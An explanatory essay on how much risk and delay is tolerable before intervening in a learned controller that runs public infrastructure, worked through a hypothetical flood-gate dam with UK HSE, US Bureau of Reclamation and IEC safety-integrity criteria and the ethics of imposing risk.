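# How much harm or delay is acceptable before intervening in an automated system that controls public infrastructure

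## What has to be decided before an automated system is allowed to run public infrastructure?

Public infrastructure is the grids, treatment works, dams, railways and roads that supply a population with power, water and transport. Automatic devices have run parts of it for generations. A float valve closes when a tank is full, and a relay disconnects a power line when the current climbs too high. An engineer wrote each of these rules, and another engineer can read and check them. Some newer systems use a *learned controller*, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules an engineer wrote. Its operator can test it on a thousand storms and still not be certain how it will respond to the next one.

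Both kinds of system sometimes fail, so whoever runs the equipment needs a way to intervene. *Intervention* means an action by a person or a separate system that overrides, corrects or stops the controller. Someone has to decide in advance when to intervene, which requires three limits that people often confuse: the risk that the system may impose on the public in a year, the measured value at which intervention starts, and how long a dangerous condition may last. An operator can get one of these limits right and another badly wrong. On a dam, the first is a probability, the second is a water level in metres, and the third is a number of hours.

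### A reservoir above a town

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a learned controller operates the flood gates of a reservoir above a town. The normal maximum level is 99.5 m. At 102.0 m the dam overtops, meaning water runs over the crest, where no gate can hold it back. If the controller fails in a storm, the level rises 0.5 m an hour. Stopping the rise takes 2 hours: 15 minutes to detect the failure, 15 to decide, 60 to warn people downstream and 30 to move the gates. A real reservoir would fill less steadily, but a constant rate simplifies the arithmetic.

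*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, distinguishes errors of omission, where a system does not act when it should, from errors of commission, where it acts inappropriately. The paper argues that training prepares a system for the variation in its data, and that in truly new conditions the system may do nothing, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. At the dam, an error of omission would leave the gates shut while the storm fills the reservoir, whereas an error of commission could open them fully and flood the town without warning. The numbers above are for the error of omission, which is slower and leaves people time to respond.

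### From fault to harm

The fault comes first and may exist long before anyone can see it. If a controller has learned the wrong response to extreme inflow, the gauges will look normal through every dry month, and the fault will raise the water level only when a storm comes.

Suppose the operator has decided to intervene as soon as the level passes 99.5 m. That value is the *trip point*, the measured value at which intervention starts.

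| What happens | Time since the trip point | Level |
|---|---|---|
| The level passes the trip point | 0 h 00 min | 99.50 m |
| Staff detect the failure | 0 h 15 min | 99.63 m |
| They decide to open the gates | 0 h 30 min | 99.75 m |
| They finish warning people downstream | 1 h 30 min | 100.25 m |
| The gates reach position and the rise stops | 2 h 00 min | 100.50 m |
| The dam would overtop if nobody had intervened | 5 h 00 min | 102.00 m |

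Two durations matter most. The *available time* is how long it takes to get from the trip point to the harm if nothing intervenes, here five hours. The *response time* is how long it takes from the trip point for the correction to take effect, including detection, decision, actuation (physically carrying out the order) and the lag of the physical process. Here it is two hours, and the dam survives because the response time is shorter than the available time.

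Detection takes up part of the response time because someone still has to notice and believe a reading after it passes the trip point. Waves disturb a gauge, so software smooths the signal before it raises an alarm. On a power grid, the delay in detection alone can make a response too late. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an Idaho National Laboratory report on electricity transmission and distribution, tell engineers to count the whole delay, from the moment a sensor produces a value, through the communication network and the model, to the control command. They give the example of a system that should adjust a battery within one second but whose data take five seconds to arrive. A better model would not help, so the engineers would have to shorten the path, for instance by moving the computation to the substation.

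*Dead time* is the part of the response time between ordering a correction and its taking effect. At the dam it lasts 90 minutes, assuming the level keeps climbing at the full rate until the gates have finished moving. An operator who gives the right order at 99.75 m will still see the water rise another 0.75 m, and may well start to doubt the order.

The *point of no return* is the last state from which a correction can still prevent the harm. If the water rises 0.5 m an hour and the response takes two hours, that point is 101.0 m. A response that begins there stops the rise just as the water reaches the crest, leaving no margin for a gauge that reads low or a gate that jams.

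### Three limits on one dam

A *tolerable risk limit* is the highest yearly chance of death or other harm that a regulator or operator allows a hazard to impose, and some regulators publish figures for it. For the reservoir, it would cap the chance that a flood from the dam kills someone in the town in any one year. The limit applies to the dam's whole life in service, so the duty operator cannot use it to decide whether to intervene when the gauge reads 100.3 m. Engineers use it earlier, when they decide how dependable the equipment around the controller has to be.

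Much of that equipment consists of *protective functions*. A protective function is a separate system that watches for one dangerous condition and brings the process to a safe state. The dam's might have its own level gauge, its own power supply and its own means of moving the gates, with no input from the learned controller. It can fail too: the gauge sticks, or the battery is flat. Its *probability of failure on demand* is the chance that it does not work when it is needed. For the failure in the example, the yearly risk then comes from a short multiplication:

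overtoppings per year = controller failures in storms per year × probability of failure on demand

Multiplying again by the chance that an overtopping kills someone gives the yearly risk to compare with the tolerable limit. The formula assumes that the controller and the protective function fail independently. If both read the same gauge, one stuck float disables both, and the true risk is higher than the formula gives.

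The trip point is a limit on the water level, whereas the time limit is a limit on how long the level may rise without a response. If the water rises from 99.5 m at 0.5 m an hour, the harm is five hours away. The correction takes two hours, so intervention must start within three hours, by which time the water will have reached 101.0 m. The two limits coincide only at that rate. In a heavier storm, the water would reach 101.0 m sooner and be less than two hours from the crest, so an operator who relied on the level alone would start too late.

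Suppose someone sets the trip point at 101.5 m, half a metre below the crest. At that level, one hour remains before the water reaches the crest, but the correction takes two. The dam would overtop even if every component of the protective function worked perfectly, so for this failure the probability of failure on demand is in effect 1. The yearly risk then equals the rate at which the controller fails in storms. A badly placed trip point can therefore break the yearly limit on its own, and more reliable hardware would not fix this.

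A very low trip point creates a different problem, the *needless intervention*, which is an intervention when no harm would have followed. Engineers call it a spurious trip or a false alarm. With the trip point at 99.5 m, the top of the normal range, staff would sound warnings and release water in storms that the controller was handling well. Utilities already face this kind of choice. Stewart and colleagues point to Pacific Gas and Electric and other utilities, which deliberately cut power in high wind and drought so that a faulty line cannot start a wildfire. Customers lose power whether or not a line would have sparked.

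Stopping the learned controller also requires a *fallback*, a simpler automatic or manual control that takes over the gates, such as a fixed table of gate openings for each water level or a person at a panel. Stewart and colleagues recommend a manual override for every such system on the grid, and a return to human operators or conservative rules whenever the model's outputs leave their expected bounds or its confidence is low. They also report that some utilities run "watchdog" programs, which monitor the model's input data and processing time. Such a watchdog is useful but does a different job from a protective function. On the dam, it would check whether the controller was working properly, but the water could rise even if the controller passed every check.

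The remaining decision is who intervenes. Sharma and Pursiainen sort the options by how much of the decision a person keeps. They reserve full automation, in which the system acts without routine human involvement, for routine operation and for jobs such as balancing load within milliseconds, where a person is too slow. In supervised operation, the machine acts and a person may override it. Where an error could do major harm, they want the machine to wait for explicit approval, and in a crisis they want people to set the goals and limits themselves. The dam as described falls under supervised operation. It has 15 minutes set aside for a decision because a person makes it, and a faster process might not allow that long. The scheme is an argument about where people should be involved, based on EU law, international safety standards and research on crises, and it does not include measured failure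 rates for any of the arrangements.

### What learned systems do in infrastructure in 2025 and 2026

A learned controller that operated flood gates would have more direct control than most learned systems in use today. On the electricity grid, which has the best-documented cases, most learned systems forecast or advise, while people or conventional software still operate the equipment. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, October 2026) gives forecasting demand and ranking maintenance jobs as typical uses. Wilden reports that uneven outputs and outputs that nobody can audit are holding back wider use. One expert told her that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. This is a serious problem for the limits discussed here, because an operator who cannot reconstruct a failure can hardly estimate how often it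 will recur.

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90% of the state's electric load, uses machine learning for forecasting. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two deployed machine-learning tools. They predict how much charge the grid's batteries hold and how much power large flexible consumers will draw, in five-minute steps for the next two hours and in hourly steps for the next day and week. The main forecast averages several models, and an additional neural network adds a forecast for some extreme weather. A wrong forecast can still hurt people, but only through the decision of an operator, who can disregard it.

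According to the same document, ERCOT's machine-learning tool for catching errors in market prices was still in development in August 2025, and the existing rule-based check could miss some errors for more than six months. Faster real-time optimisation of the grid is listed only as a potential use, as are language models that would recommend emergency actions such as cutting off load. ERCOT attributes the slow adoption partly to the difficulty of explaining what the models do.

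Advisory systems are mostly at the trial stage. In 2025 CAISO, which operates most of California's grid, was piloting an assistant that reads outage reports, matches them with grid and weather data and answers staff questions in ordinary language. Stewart and colleagues describe it as a co-pilot for people who still make the decisions. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* reports a similar effort that is further from service, in which Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services are testing operator aids in the laboratory's own control centre. Other projects concern planning. Walton's *Machine Learning Curves* (2026) reports that ERCOT is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for grid connections. Reviewers have months to find an error in a connection study, so a trip point in metres or volts is of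 little use there.

Direct control is rarer, and the evidence for it is thinner. Stewart and colleagues give the example of Entergy Louisiana, a utility whose system uses smart-meter data and has reportedly prevented 536 outages and more than 48,000 minutes of lost supply. They took these figures from the trade press. The system predicts which transformers are close to failure, so that crews can replace them, and automatically reroutes power around problems. Only the rerouting is control in the sense that matters for intervention, and the totals do not show how much of the benefit came from it. Stewart and colleagues write that the industry is still cautious about fully autonomous grid optimisation. Researchers have studied controllers that learn by trial and error for battery dispatch and network switching, and in some designs a physics-based program must verify the action a neural network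 proposes.

Research funding is moving towards more autonomy. In July 2026 the US Department of Energy announced 278 research projects, and POWER Magazine's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* lists among them a "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine" for local distribution networks. The project does not control any equipment yet. Unofficial use may be further along than official use. *SoK*, a 2026 survey by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues from the Australian research agency CSIRO, argues that infrastructure organisations are adopting generative and agentic AI (systems that produce text or code, or carry out tasks with software tools) faster than methods of assurance mature. This includes "shadow AI", which staff use for troubleshooting or incident analysis without approval or records. Nobody can set a limit on a system that is missing from the inventory. Nine cyber agencies had already issued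 joint guidance on AI in industrial control systems in December 2025.

Setting a separate limit for each controller may also miss risks that arise from how controllers interact. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes thousands of simulations in which researchers gave AI to more and more of the operators on one grid. The grid's overall performance began to slip because operators without AI could not make sense of unexpected moves by those who had it. This result comes from a model, and no published case has yet shown the effect at scale on a real grid. Still, it suggests that a controller's yearly risk depends on what its neighbours are running.

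Stewart and colleagues rank uses of AI in the power grid by how bad a failure would be, with autonomous grid control in the highest class and predictive maintenance in the lowest. They also rate the consequences of doing without AI. For autonomous control those consequences are moderate, which supports the industry's caution, at least for now. But the ratings are qualitative judgements about what happens after an attack succeeds or a corrupted model causes a failure. They don't include how often such failures would occur, so no one can use them to compare a use with a tolerable risk limit.

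## How much risk of death do regulators accept from infrastructure?

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work in Britain, first published limits on tolerable risk in 1988. Sir Frank Layfield, who held the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, had recommended that it do so. HSE revised this guidance in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992) and extended the approach to the other industries it regulates in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001).

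HSE uses "tolerable" in a narrow sense. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for the sake of some benefit and trust that someone is controlling it. They would take an acceptable risk more or less as it stands. The scheme divides risks into three regions:

| Region | Yearly risk of death to one person | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 10,000 for the public, or 1 in 1,000 for workers | The activity must change or stop, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
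| Tolerable | From those limits down to 1 in a million | The operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | HSE does not usually press for more, but the operator's legal duty remains |

The figures apply to a hypothetical person with a fixed relation to the hazard, such as someone who lives in the nearest house. An average over a whole town could hide a high risk to a few streets.

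In its 1992 document, HSE started with the limit for workers, estimating that about 1 in 1,000 a year was the highest risk of death that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Fishermen faced a higher risk, as did some small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots. HSE then set the public limit ten times lower, which happened to match the average yearly risk of dying in a traffic accident. One in a million was roughly the risk of a fatal electric shock at home. These comparisons show what risks people in Britain lived with around 1990, but they don't establish that imposing similar risks on them is justified.

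HSE describes the figures as guidelines and says the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the fatality rate in construction was 1 in 21,438, far below the workers' limit. The public's average yearly risk of death from gas in the late 1990s was about 1 in 1.5 million, within the broadly acceptable region. HSE still took enforcement action, because landlords who skipped gas safety checks exposed their tenants to a much higher risk than average.

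HSE's benchmark for new nuclear stations is a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year for any member of the public, which is stricter than its limit of 1 in 10,000 for large industrial plant in general. Michael Barnes, who held the inquiry into the proposed Hinkley Point C station, suggested the stricter figure as a limit, and HSE adopted it as a benchmark because a new design could broadly achieve it. HSE also uses 1 in 100,000 when it advises on new housing near hazardous chemical plants, and in most cases advises against a significant development if the risk would be higher. Refusing permission for new housing costs much less than altering the plant.

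### As low as reasonably practicable

An operator who meets the limit still has to look for further improvements. British law requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", and regulators usually express the duty as keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The operator may reject a safety measure only if the money, time and trouble it would take are grossly out of proportion to the harm it would prevent. Whatever the risk estimate, the operator must at least follow established good practice.

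HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, guidance for inspectors of hazardous installations, gives rough multiples for judging whether the cost of a safety measure is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. An inspector divides the cost of the measure by the number of deaths it would prevent, then compares the result with the value of preventing one death, which the guidance puts at about £1 million. Near the broadly acceptable region, the operator must pay at least 1 times that value, and possibly 2. At the boundary of the unacceptable region, the multiple is at least 10. Inspectors use their judgement between those points. A measure that costs £5 million for each death prevented would therefore be compulsory at the upper boundary, but an operator whose risk is close to 1 in a million could probably decline it.

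This part of the scheme is under revision. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) accepts the framework but criticises its use in the nuclear industry, where companies and inspectors now treat the figures for very low risk as mandatory targets. It also finds the case law inconsistent. One Supreme Court judge, for example, called "gross disproportion" an unjustified gloss on the statute. The review recommends a test of plain proportionality and says the government should define what risk is tolerable for nuclear power. The new test would come through general health and safety law, so it could affect other industries too.

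In *Government Response to the Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026), the government accepted the review's finding that nuclear regulation was overly cautious. Ministers planned to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation and appoint an expert panel on tolerability to report by June 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*. The Office for Nuclear Regulation published draft principles for consultation in late July while still waiting for the panel's findings (ONR, 2026). The draft changes the radiation dose below which inspectors should stop asking for improvements. For people off the site during normal operation, it rises from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts a year. At the review's risk factor of 5% per sievert, the corresponding yearly risk of death rises from 1 in a million to 1 in 200,000.

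### Accidents that kill many people at once

A limit on individual risk does not account for how many people a single accident could kill. Suppose two dams each expose everyone living below them to a 1 in 100,000 risk of death per year. One stands above a farmhouse and the other above a town of 20,000 people. A failure of the second could be a national disaster. In 1963, water overtopped a dam in northern Italy and killed more than 2,000 people.

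Engineers show this kind of risk with a frequency-against-deaths curve, or FN curve. The horizontal axis is a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N *or more* people. For example, a chemical works might have two possible accidents, one that kills 5 people and happens on average once in 1,000 years, and one that kills 100 and happens on average once in 20,000 years. The curve starts at 0.00105 a year, the sum of the two frequencies, because both accidents kill at least one person. It drops to 0.00005 beyond 5 deaths and to zero beyond 100. An FN curve never rises, because every accident that kills at least 100 people also kills at least 10. A regulator can draw a limit line on the same graph, and a plant fails if its curve crosses the line at any point.

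HSE fixes one point for such a line by regarding an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The imaginary works would meet this criterion, because its only accident of that size has a frequency of 1 in 20,000 a year. HSE based the criterion on its study of industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after safety improvements. It warns that the criterion may not be valid for very different hazards, such as a burst dam.

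A closer comparison for flooding in HSE's 1992 document is the Thames Barrier, which protects London from tidal surges. Its specification required the chance of a tide overtopping it to be below 1 in 1,000 a year. HSE inferred from the barrier and Canvey Island that where society has little choice about a major risk, it will tolerate a yearly chance of at most 1 in 1,000, and wants 1 in 5,000 if possible. This is a rough inference from two cases, and it doesn't set a precise limit for a dam above a particular town.

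### What an American dam owner uses

The US Bureau of Reclamation is responsible for 360 dams and dikes in the western United States whose failure could do serious harm. Bureau of Reclamation's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) relate the yearly chance that a dam fails to the number of people the failure would kill:

| Deaths if the dam fails | Yearly chance of failure at the guideline |
|---|---|
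| Up to 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 to 1,000 | 0.001 divided by the number of deaths |
| More than 1,000 | 1 in a million |

The middle row holds the average loss of life at 0.001 deaths a year, so if a failure would kill 100 people, the guideline for the chance of failure is 1 in 100,000 a year. The bottom row reflects diminishing returns, because without it the agency would spend money on dams already very unlikely to fail while dams more likely to fail waited for repairs. The agency still expects staff to examine closely any dam whose failure could cause extreme loss of life.

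The agency explains the top row using the average American's risk of dying from any cause, which was about 0.009 in 2019. That is around 90 times the guideline of 1 in 10,000, so living below a dam that meets the guideline adds comparatively little to a typical resident's risk.

The American figures refer to the chance that a dam fails, whereas HSE's individual limits refer to the chance that a particular person dies, and that person may be away from home or may escape. The two chances are equal only for someone who is certain to die if the dam fails. Exceeding the bureau's figures also has different consequences. A higher estimate strengthens the case for reducing the risk or studying it further, but engineers can leave a dam above the guideline if they justify it in writing, and they can recommend work on a dam below it. The bureau makes no claim about what risk society should tolerate.

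For an event that would kill 50 people, the bureau's guideline is a 1 in 50,000 chance a year, ten times stricter than HSE's figure for industrial accidents. The comparison is rough because HSE's figure is the level at which a risk becomes intolerable, while the bureau's is the level at which the case for action becomes stronger.

The estimates behind the American chart are uncertain too. Teams of specialists describe each way a dam could fail, break it into steps and judge the probability of each step. They estimate deaths mainly from the severity of the flood and the warning time, based on about 60 past cases. More warning therefore reduces the estimated deaths even if the chance of failure stays the same.

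### From a yearly limit to a reliable machine

None of these limits tells an engineer what equipment to buy. For that, the engineer has to work out how often the protective function may fail, which takes three more numbers for the reservoir, all invented. A dangerous storm comes once in 10 years. The learned controller fails in 1 dangerous storm out of 10. If the dam overtops, the most exposed resident has a 0.3 chance of dying. Without a protective function or any other intervention, that resident's yearly risk is:

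0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.003

This is 30 times the British limit for the public. The operator needs a target for this one hazard, and it should be stricter than 1 in 10,000, because the same resident could also die if an earthquake or seepage destroyed the dam. Suppose the operator chooses 1 in 100,000, the benchmark for new nuclear stations. Dividing the target by the unprotected risk gives the highest tolerable probability of failure on demand:

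0.00001 ÷ 0.003 = 0.0033, or 1 in 300

Engineers sort such requirements into *safety integrity levels*, or SILs, which come from the international standard IEC 61508. For protective functions that have to act no more than once a year, the ranges are:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | As odds |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
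| SIL 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

The dam needs a SIL 2 system, but the specification also has to set a limit of 1 failure in 300 demands. Equipment that fails once in 100 demands only just qualifies as SIL 2 and would leave the resident with a risk of 3 in 100,000, three times the target.

That figure covers the whole chain, from the gauge that measures the water, through the control logic, to the motor that moves the gate. The standard also sets requirements for how engineers design, check and maintain the system, and these are stricter at higher levels. They matter especially for software because one programming error can make every copy of a program fail at once. In 1992, HSE thought the lowest probability of failure anyone could justifiably claim for a computer-based reactor protection system was 1 in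 10,000 per demand, the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4. Modern British nuclear plants had to back up such a system with a simpler one that used conventional wiring.

Nobody can confirm a figure of 1 in 300 by waiting for failures. The controller fails in a dangerous storm once in 100 years on average, so the protective function would miss a demand about once in 30,000 years. Engineers estimate its reliability from the failure rates of its parts and from how often staff test them. A gate motor that has seized may give no sign until somebody tries to use it. On average the fault stays hidden for half the time between tests, so for a single part:

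probability of failure on demand ≈ hidden failures per year × years between tests ÷ 2

If the motor develops a hidden fault once in 50 years and staff test it every year, the chance that it is faulty when needed is 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2, or 1 in 100. Testing it every four months lowers that to 1 in 300. The motor would still use up the entire allowance, leaving none for the gauge or the logic, so the operator would have to test even more often or install a second motor.

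Other safeguards can provide part of the risk reduction. Engineers call each independent barrier between a fault and the harm a *protection layer*. The ordinary controller is one layer, and others might be an alarm that prompts a trained operator or a spillway that needs no gates. Engineers multiply the layers' failure probabilities to get the probability that all of them fail. If an alarm and an operator would stop 9 out of 10 of these events, the protective function could fail once in 30 demands, which is only SIL 1. For this to work, the operator would need enough time to act and the alarm would need its own gauge.

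The learned controller's failure rate is the least certain number in the calculation, and it may be impossible to know in advance. In the process industries, a companion standard, IEC 61511, does not let designers claim a failure rate below 1 in 10 for an ordinary control system that they have not built to the safety standard. Even 1 in 10 could be too low for a learned controller in an unfamiliar storm. If it failed in half of all dangerous storms, the unprotected risk would be 0.015 a year. The protective function could then fail at most once in 1,500 demands, which would require SIL 3.

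A larger town can also make the requirement stricter. With a protective function that fails once in 300 demands, the dam overtops about once in 30,000 years. If every overtopping destroyed the dam, the American guideline would allow this frequency only for a flood that killed no more than 30 people. For 100 deaths the guideline is 1 in 100,000 a year, so the protective function could fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3. Even then, overtopping alone would reach the guideline's limit, which the bureau applies to the combined risk from every way the dam could fail.

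Whether a British operator would have to pay for the improvement from 1 in 300 to 1 in 1,000 depends on its cost and the risk to residents. The improvement would prevent about 0.000023 overtoppings a year. At 100 deaths each, that is 0.07 deaths over 30 years, which the inspectors' guidance would value at about £70,000. If the residents' risk were close to 1 in a million, the operator would have to spend at least that much, and possibly twice as much. At the boundary of the unacceptable region, it would have to spend at least £700,000. The most exposed resident's risk of 1 in 100,000 lies between these two levels, so the inspectors would have to use their judgement if the upgrade cost £300,000.

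## What justifies imposing such a risk on the public?

A resident below the dam might accept every figure in these calculations and still ask why anyone may impose a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of death on her so that other people can have water. Four common answers are that she already lives with larger risks, that removing this one would cost more than it is worth, that the new system is no more dangerous than the old one, and that the arrangement treats her fairly, whatever it does for everyone else.

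Regulators combine these answers. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, a personal paper by Holmes, an HSE official, says the British scheme draws on a limit to the risk any individual may face whatever the benefits, a comparison of costs with benefits, and the use of up-to-date technology. This works well when the criteria agree, but the same dam can pass one and fail another.

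### Risks that people already accept

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer a society's tolerance for risk from its behaviour. He assumed that society had arrived by trial and error at a roughly acceptable balance between the risks and benefits of established technologies. He estimated the deaths per hour of exposure for activities such as driving, flying and hunting, and compared them with the benefits in money terms. He concluded that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as high as involuntary ones with similar benefits. The accepted risk also rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so twice the benefit went with eight times the risk.

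On this view, a new hazard is justified if it is no worse than established hazards that bring similar benefits. Starr also proposed an upper bound of about 1 in 10,000 a year for the risk from nuclear power, because people normally accept that much risk in daily life (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*). HSE's limit for the public is the same. The process-safety consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018) write in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that HSE bases its individual risk limits on everyday risks that people know and accept, such as car travel.

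But people may live with a risk without accepting it. A commuter may drive because there is no bus, and a worker may know nothing about the dust he breathes. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested Starr's assumption that people accept the risks they live with in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978). They asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their spouses to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, and to judge how safe each ought to be. The respondents considered many of the current risks too high, which suggests that Starr had measured the risks people put up with rather than the risks they found acceptable.

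A defender of the method can point out that the survey's respondents also said they would accept more risk from useful activities and from voluntary ones, which is roughly the pattern Starr had found. The comparison also has a use that doesn't depend on consent. If a society tolerates one risk and rejects a much smaller one with similar benefits, somebody should be able to explain the difference.

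But the average risk of death on the road has fallen since around 1990, when it matched HSE's limit for the public. Road Safety GB's *Figures confirm fall in road deaths in 2025* (2026) gives 1,556 deaths in Great Britain for the year, or about 1 in 43,000 for a population of roughly 67 million. The limit is now more than four times the average road risk. If the comparison with driving justified the limit, HSE should have tightened it. The comparison also doesn't explain why the resident below the dam should bear the dam's risk on top of the risk of driving.

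### What a life saved may cost

Economists compare the cost of a safety measure with the *value of a statistical life*, which British officials usually call the value of preventing a fatality. This is the total amount that a large group of people would pay for small reductions in their own risks that together prevent, on average, one death among them. It doesn't measure what any particular person's life is worth.

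HM Treasury's *Managing risks to the public* (2005) describes how researchers obtain the figure. They might ask people what they would pay for a safety feature that cuts their yearly risk of death from 8 in 100,000 to 4 in 100,000. Suppose the average answer is £50. Among 100,000 people, the feature would prevent four deaths a year, so the value of preventing one is:

£50 × 100,000 ÷ 4 = £1.25 million

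The £50 is invented, but the result equals the Department for Transport's figure at the time, in 2002 prices. The Treasury suggested £1 million to £1.5 million per death prevented, so a road measure that prevented 25 deaths could reasonably cost £25 million to £38 million. Using these figures today would require updating them for growth in incomes and prices.

Society regards each life as having absolute worth but does not spend all its resources on preventing death, which the Treasury calls a paradox. Every safety budget therefore implies a price for a life, even if nobody has calculated it. The case for stating a value explicitly is that it makes differences between agencies visible. If one agency spends £20 million to prevent a death while another refuses to spend £500,000, moving money from the first to the second would save more people.

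One objection to asking people what they would pay for safety is that they generally want more money to accept an extra risk than they would pay to remove an equal one. The Treasury gives the example of someone who values a loss of safety at twice the equivalent gain. An operator who puts an untried controller in charge of a dam above a town is adding a risk, which suggests using the higher figure. The Treasury answers that willingness to pay suits public goods that people fund year after year, such as safety and clean air. That answer is good for improvements to an existing dam but weaker for a new hazard. Economists also disagree about the unit. Nielsen and Chilton's *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions and Health Improvements* describes three competing ways to put a monetary value on longer life (per statistical life, per year of life and per year in good health) and proposes gains in life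 expectancy as a common measure.

A more serious objection is that a total leaves out who bears the harm. At the reservoir without a protective function, the controller's failures cause an overtopping once in 100 years on average. If each flood killed 100 people, that would average one death a year. A protective function that fails once in 300 demands would prevent nearly all of these deaths, a benefit of just under £1.25 million a year. If it cost £2 million a year, it would fail a simple comparison of cost and benefit, and the most exposed resident would still face a risk 30 times the British limit. The result of the comparison would be the same if the deaths were spread thinly across the country.

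The Treasury's guidance doesn't permit this result. It adopts HSE's limits and recommends reducing high risks at virtually any cost. It also uses one national average for rich and poor, so a measure isn't valued less for protecting a poor district. Officials following HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the current guide to appraising public decisions, should show how each option affects different groups and places, and list the effects they cannot price alongside the ratio of benefits to costs. These corrections are sensible, but the limit on individual risk comes from outside cost-benefit analysis. Anyone who relies on that limit has conceded that the analysis alone does not justify the risk.

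### No worse than what it replaces

The French railway principle *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB), or "overall at least as good", requires a new transport system to be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. The European railway standard EN 50126 describes GAMAB as one way to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Because the principle applies to total safety, a driverless metro could have more accidents at its doors if a reduction in collisions made up for them. Nobody needs to price a life or agree on a limit, because passengers already use the old system and the new one leaves them no worse off overall.

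The result of this test depends on how safe the old system was. Suppose staff used to work the reservoir's gates by hand and failed in 1 out of 5 dangerous storms. A learned controller that fails in 1 out of 10 would halve the risk and pass the test, yet the risk to the nearest residents would still be far above the British limit. One answer is to compare the controller with a safer baseline than the old system, as Britain has chosen to do for self-driving vehicles.

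The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles that aims to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and roads in Great Britain safer with the vehicles than without them. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper published in June with a draft statement, sets the minimum at the same level of safety as a careful and competent driver. That is higher than the average for human drivers, which includes people who are distracted, tired or drunk.

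Some people who responded to an earlier call for evidence thought careful and competent driving was too low a standard for machines that never tire. The department replied that nobody had defined or measured a higher one, and that a draft United Nations regulation uses the same standard. It also argued that a stricter rule would delay vehicles that could save lives. That last argument depends on the vehicles being safer than human drivers. The department cites research by Waymo, an American operator, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers over 56.7 million miles. It adds that this is one company's record, and that results could differ for other operators or on British roads.

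The draft sets no numerical target. British trials are too small to show a statistically significant difference soon, safety varies by type of road, and collision figures are available only once the vehicles are in service. The department instead lists ten principles, most of them about behaviour, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and driving autonomously only within the vehicle's design limits. It assumes that vehicles that behave like careful drivers will be as safe as those drivers.

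Khlaaf and Myers West reject this kind of comparison for safety-critical AI because machines fail in unpredictably different ways from humans. A learned controller that matched an experienced gatekeeper in every test could still shut the gates in a storm that no gatekeeper would have misread. The best reply is that the Act also aims to improve road safety overall, which the Secretary of State has to assess in a yearly report. Unfamiliar kinds of accident count in that assessment like any others, but only after they have happened. That is tolerable for a small fleet of cars but much less so for a dam, where the first accident may kill hundreds of people.

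The standard isn't final, because Parliament still has to approve the text. The consultation ran until 9 September 2026, and the government plans to put the statement before Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' association. *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, a response from the technology trade body techUK, supports both the standard and the decision to describe behaviour rather than set numbers.

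Even a large overall improvement in safety could put some people at greater risk. If self-driving cars saved 100 passengers a year but killed 40 more cyclists, there would be 60 fewer deaths overall. The draft guards against this by instructing developers to avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users.

### Fairness to each exposed person

On a fourth view, a gain to one person doesn't cancel a harm to another, and the operator owes each person a separate justification. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to have others put you at risk. If that right were absolute, it would rule out driving, farming and nearly everything else. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he therefore allows the exposure if it belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. For example, the resident below the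 dam might drink water treated with chemicals from a works near someone else's house, while that person gets power from the dam. Hansson's condition fails if one district has the dam, the chemical works and the waste plant, and the benefits go elsewhere.

Philosophers who think a risk must be justified to each person disagree about whether to assess each person's complaint before or after the harm occurs. If a grid serves 10 million people and failures of its controller give each of them a 1 in a million chance of dying each year, about ten people will die each year, and nobody can say in advance which ten. Before the deaths, everyone has a tiny risk and a benefit that outweighs it, so nobody has much to complain about. Afterwards, ten people have died so that the others could have slightly cheaper power, and none of the survivors gained nearly as much as each of the ten lost.

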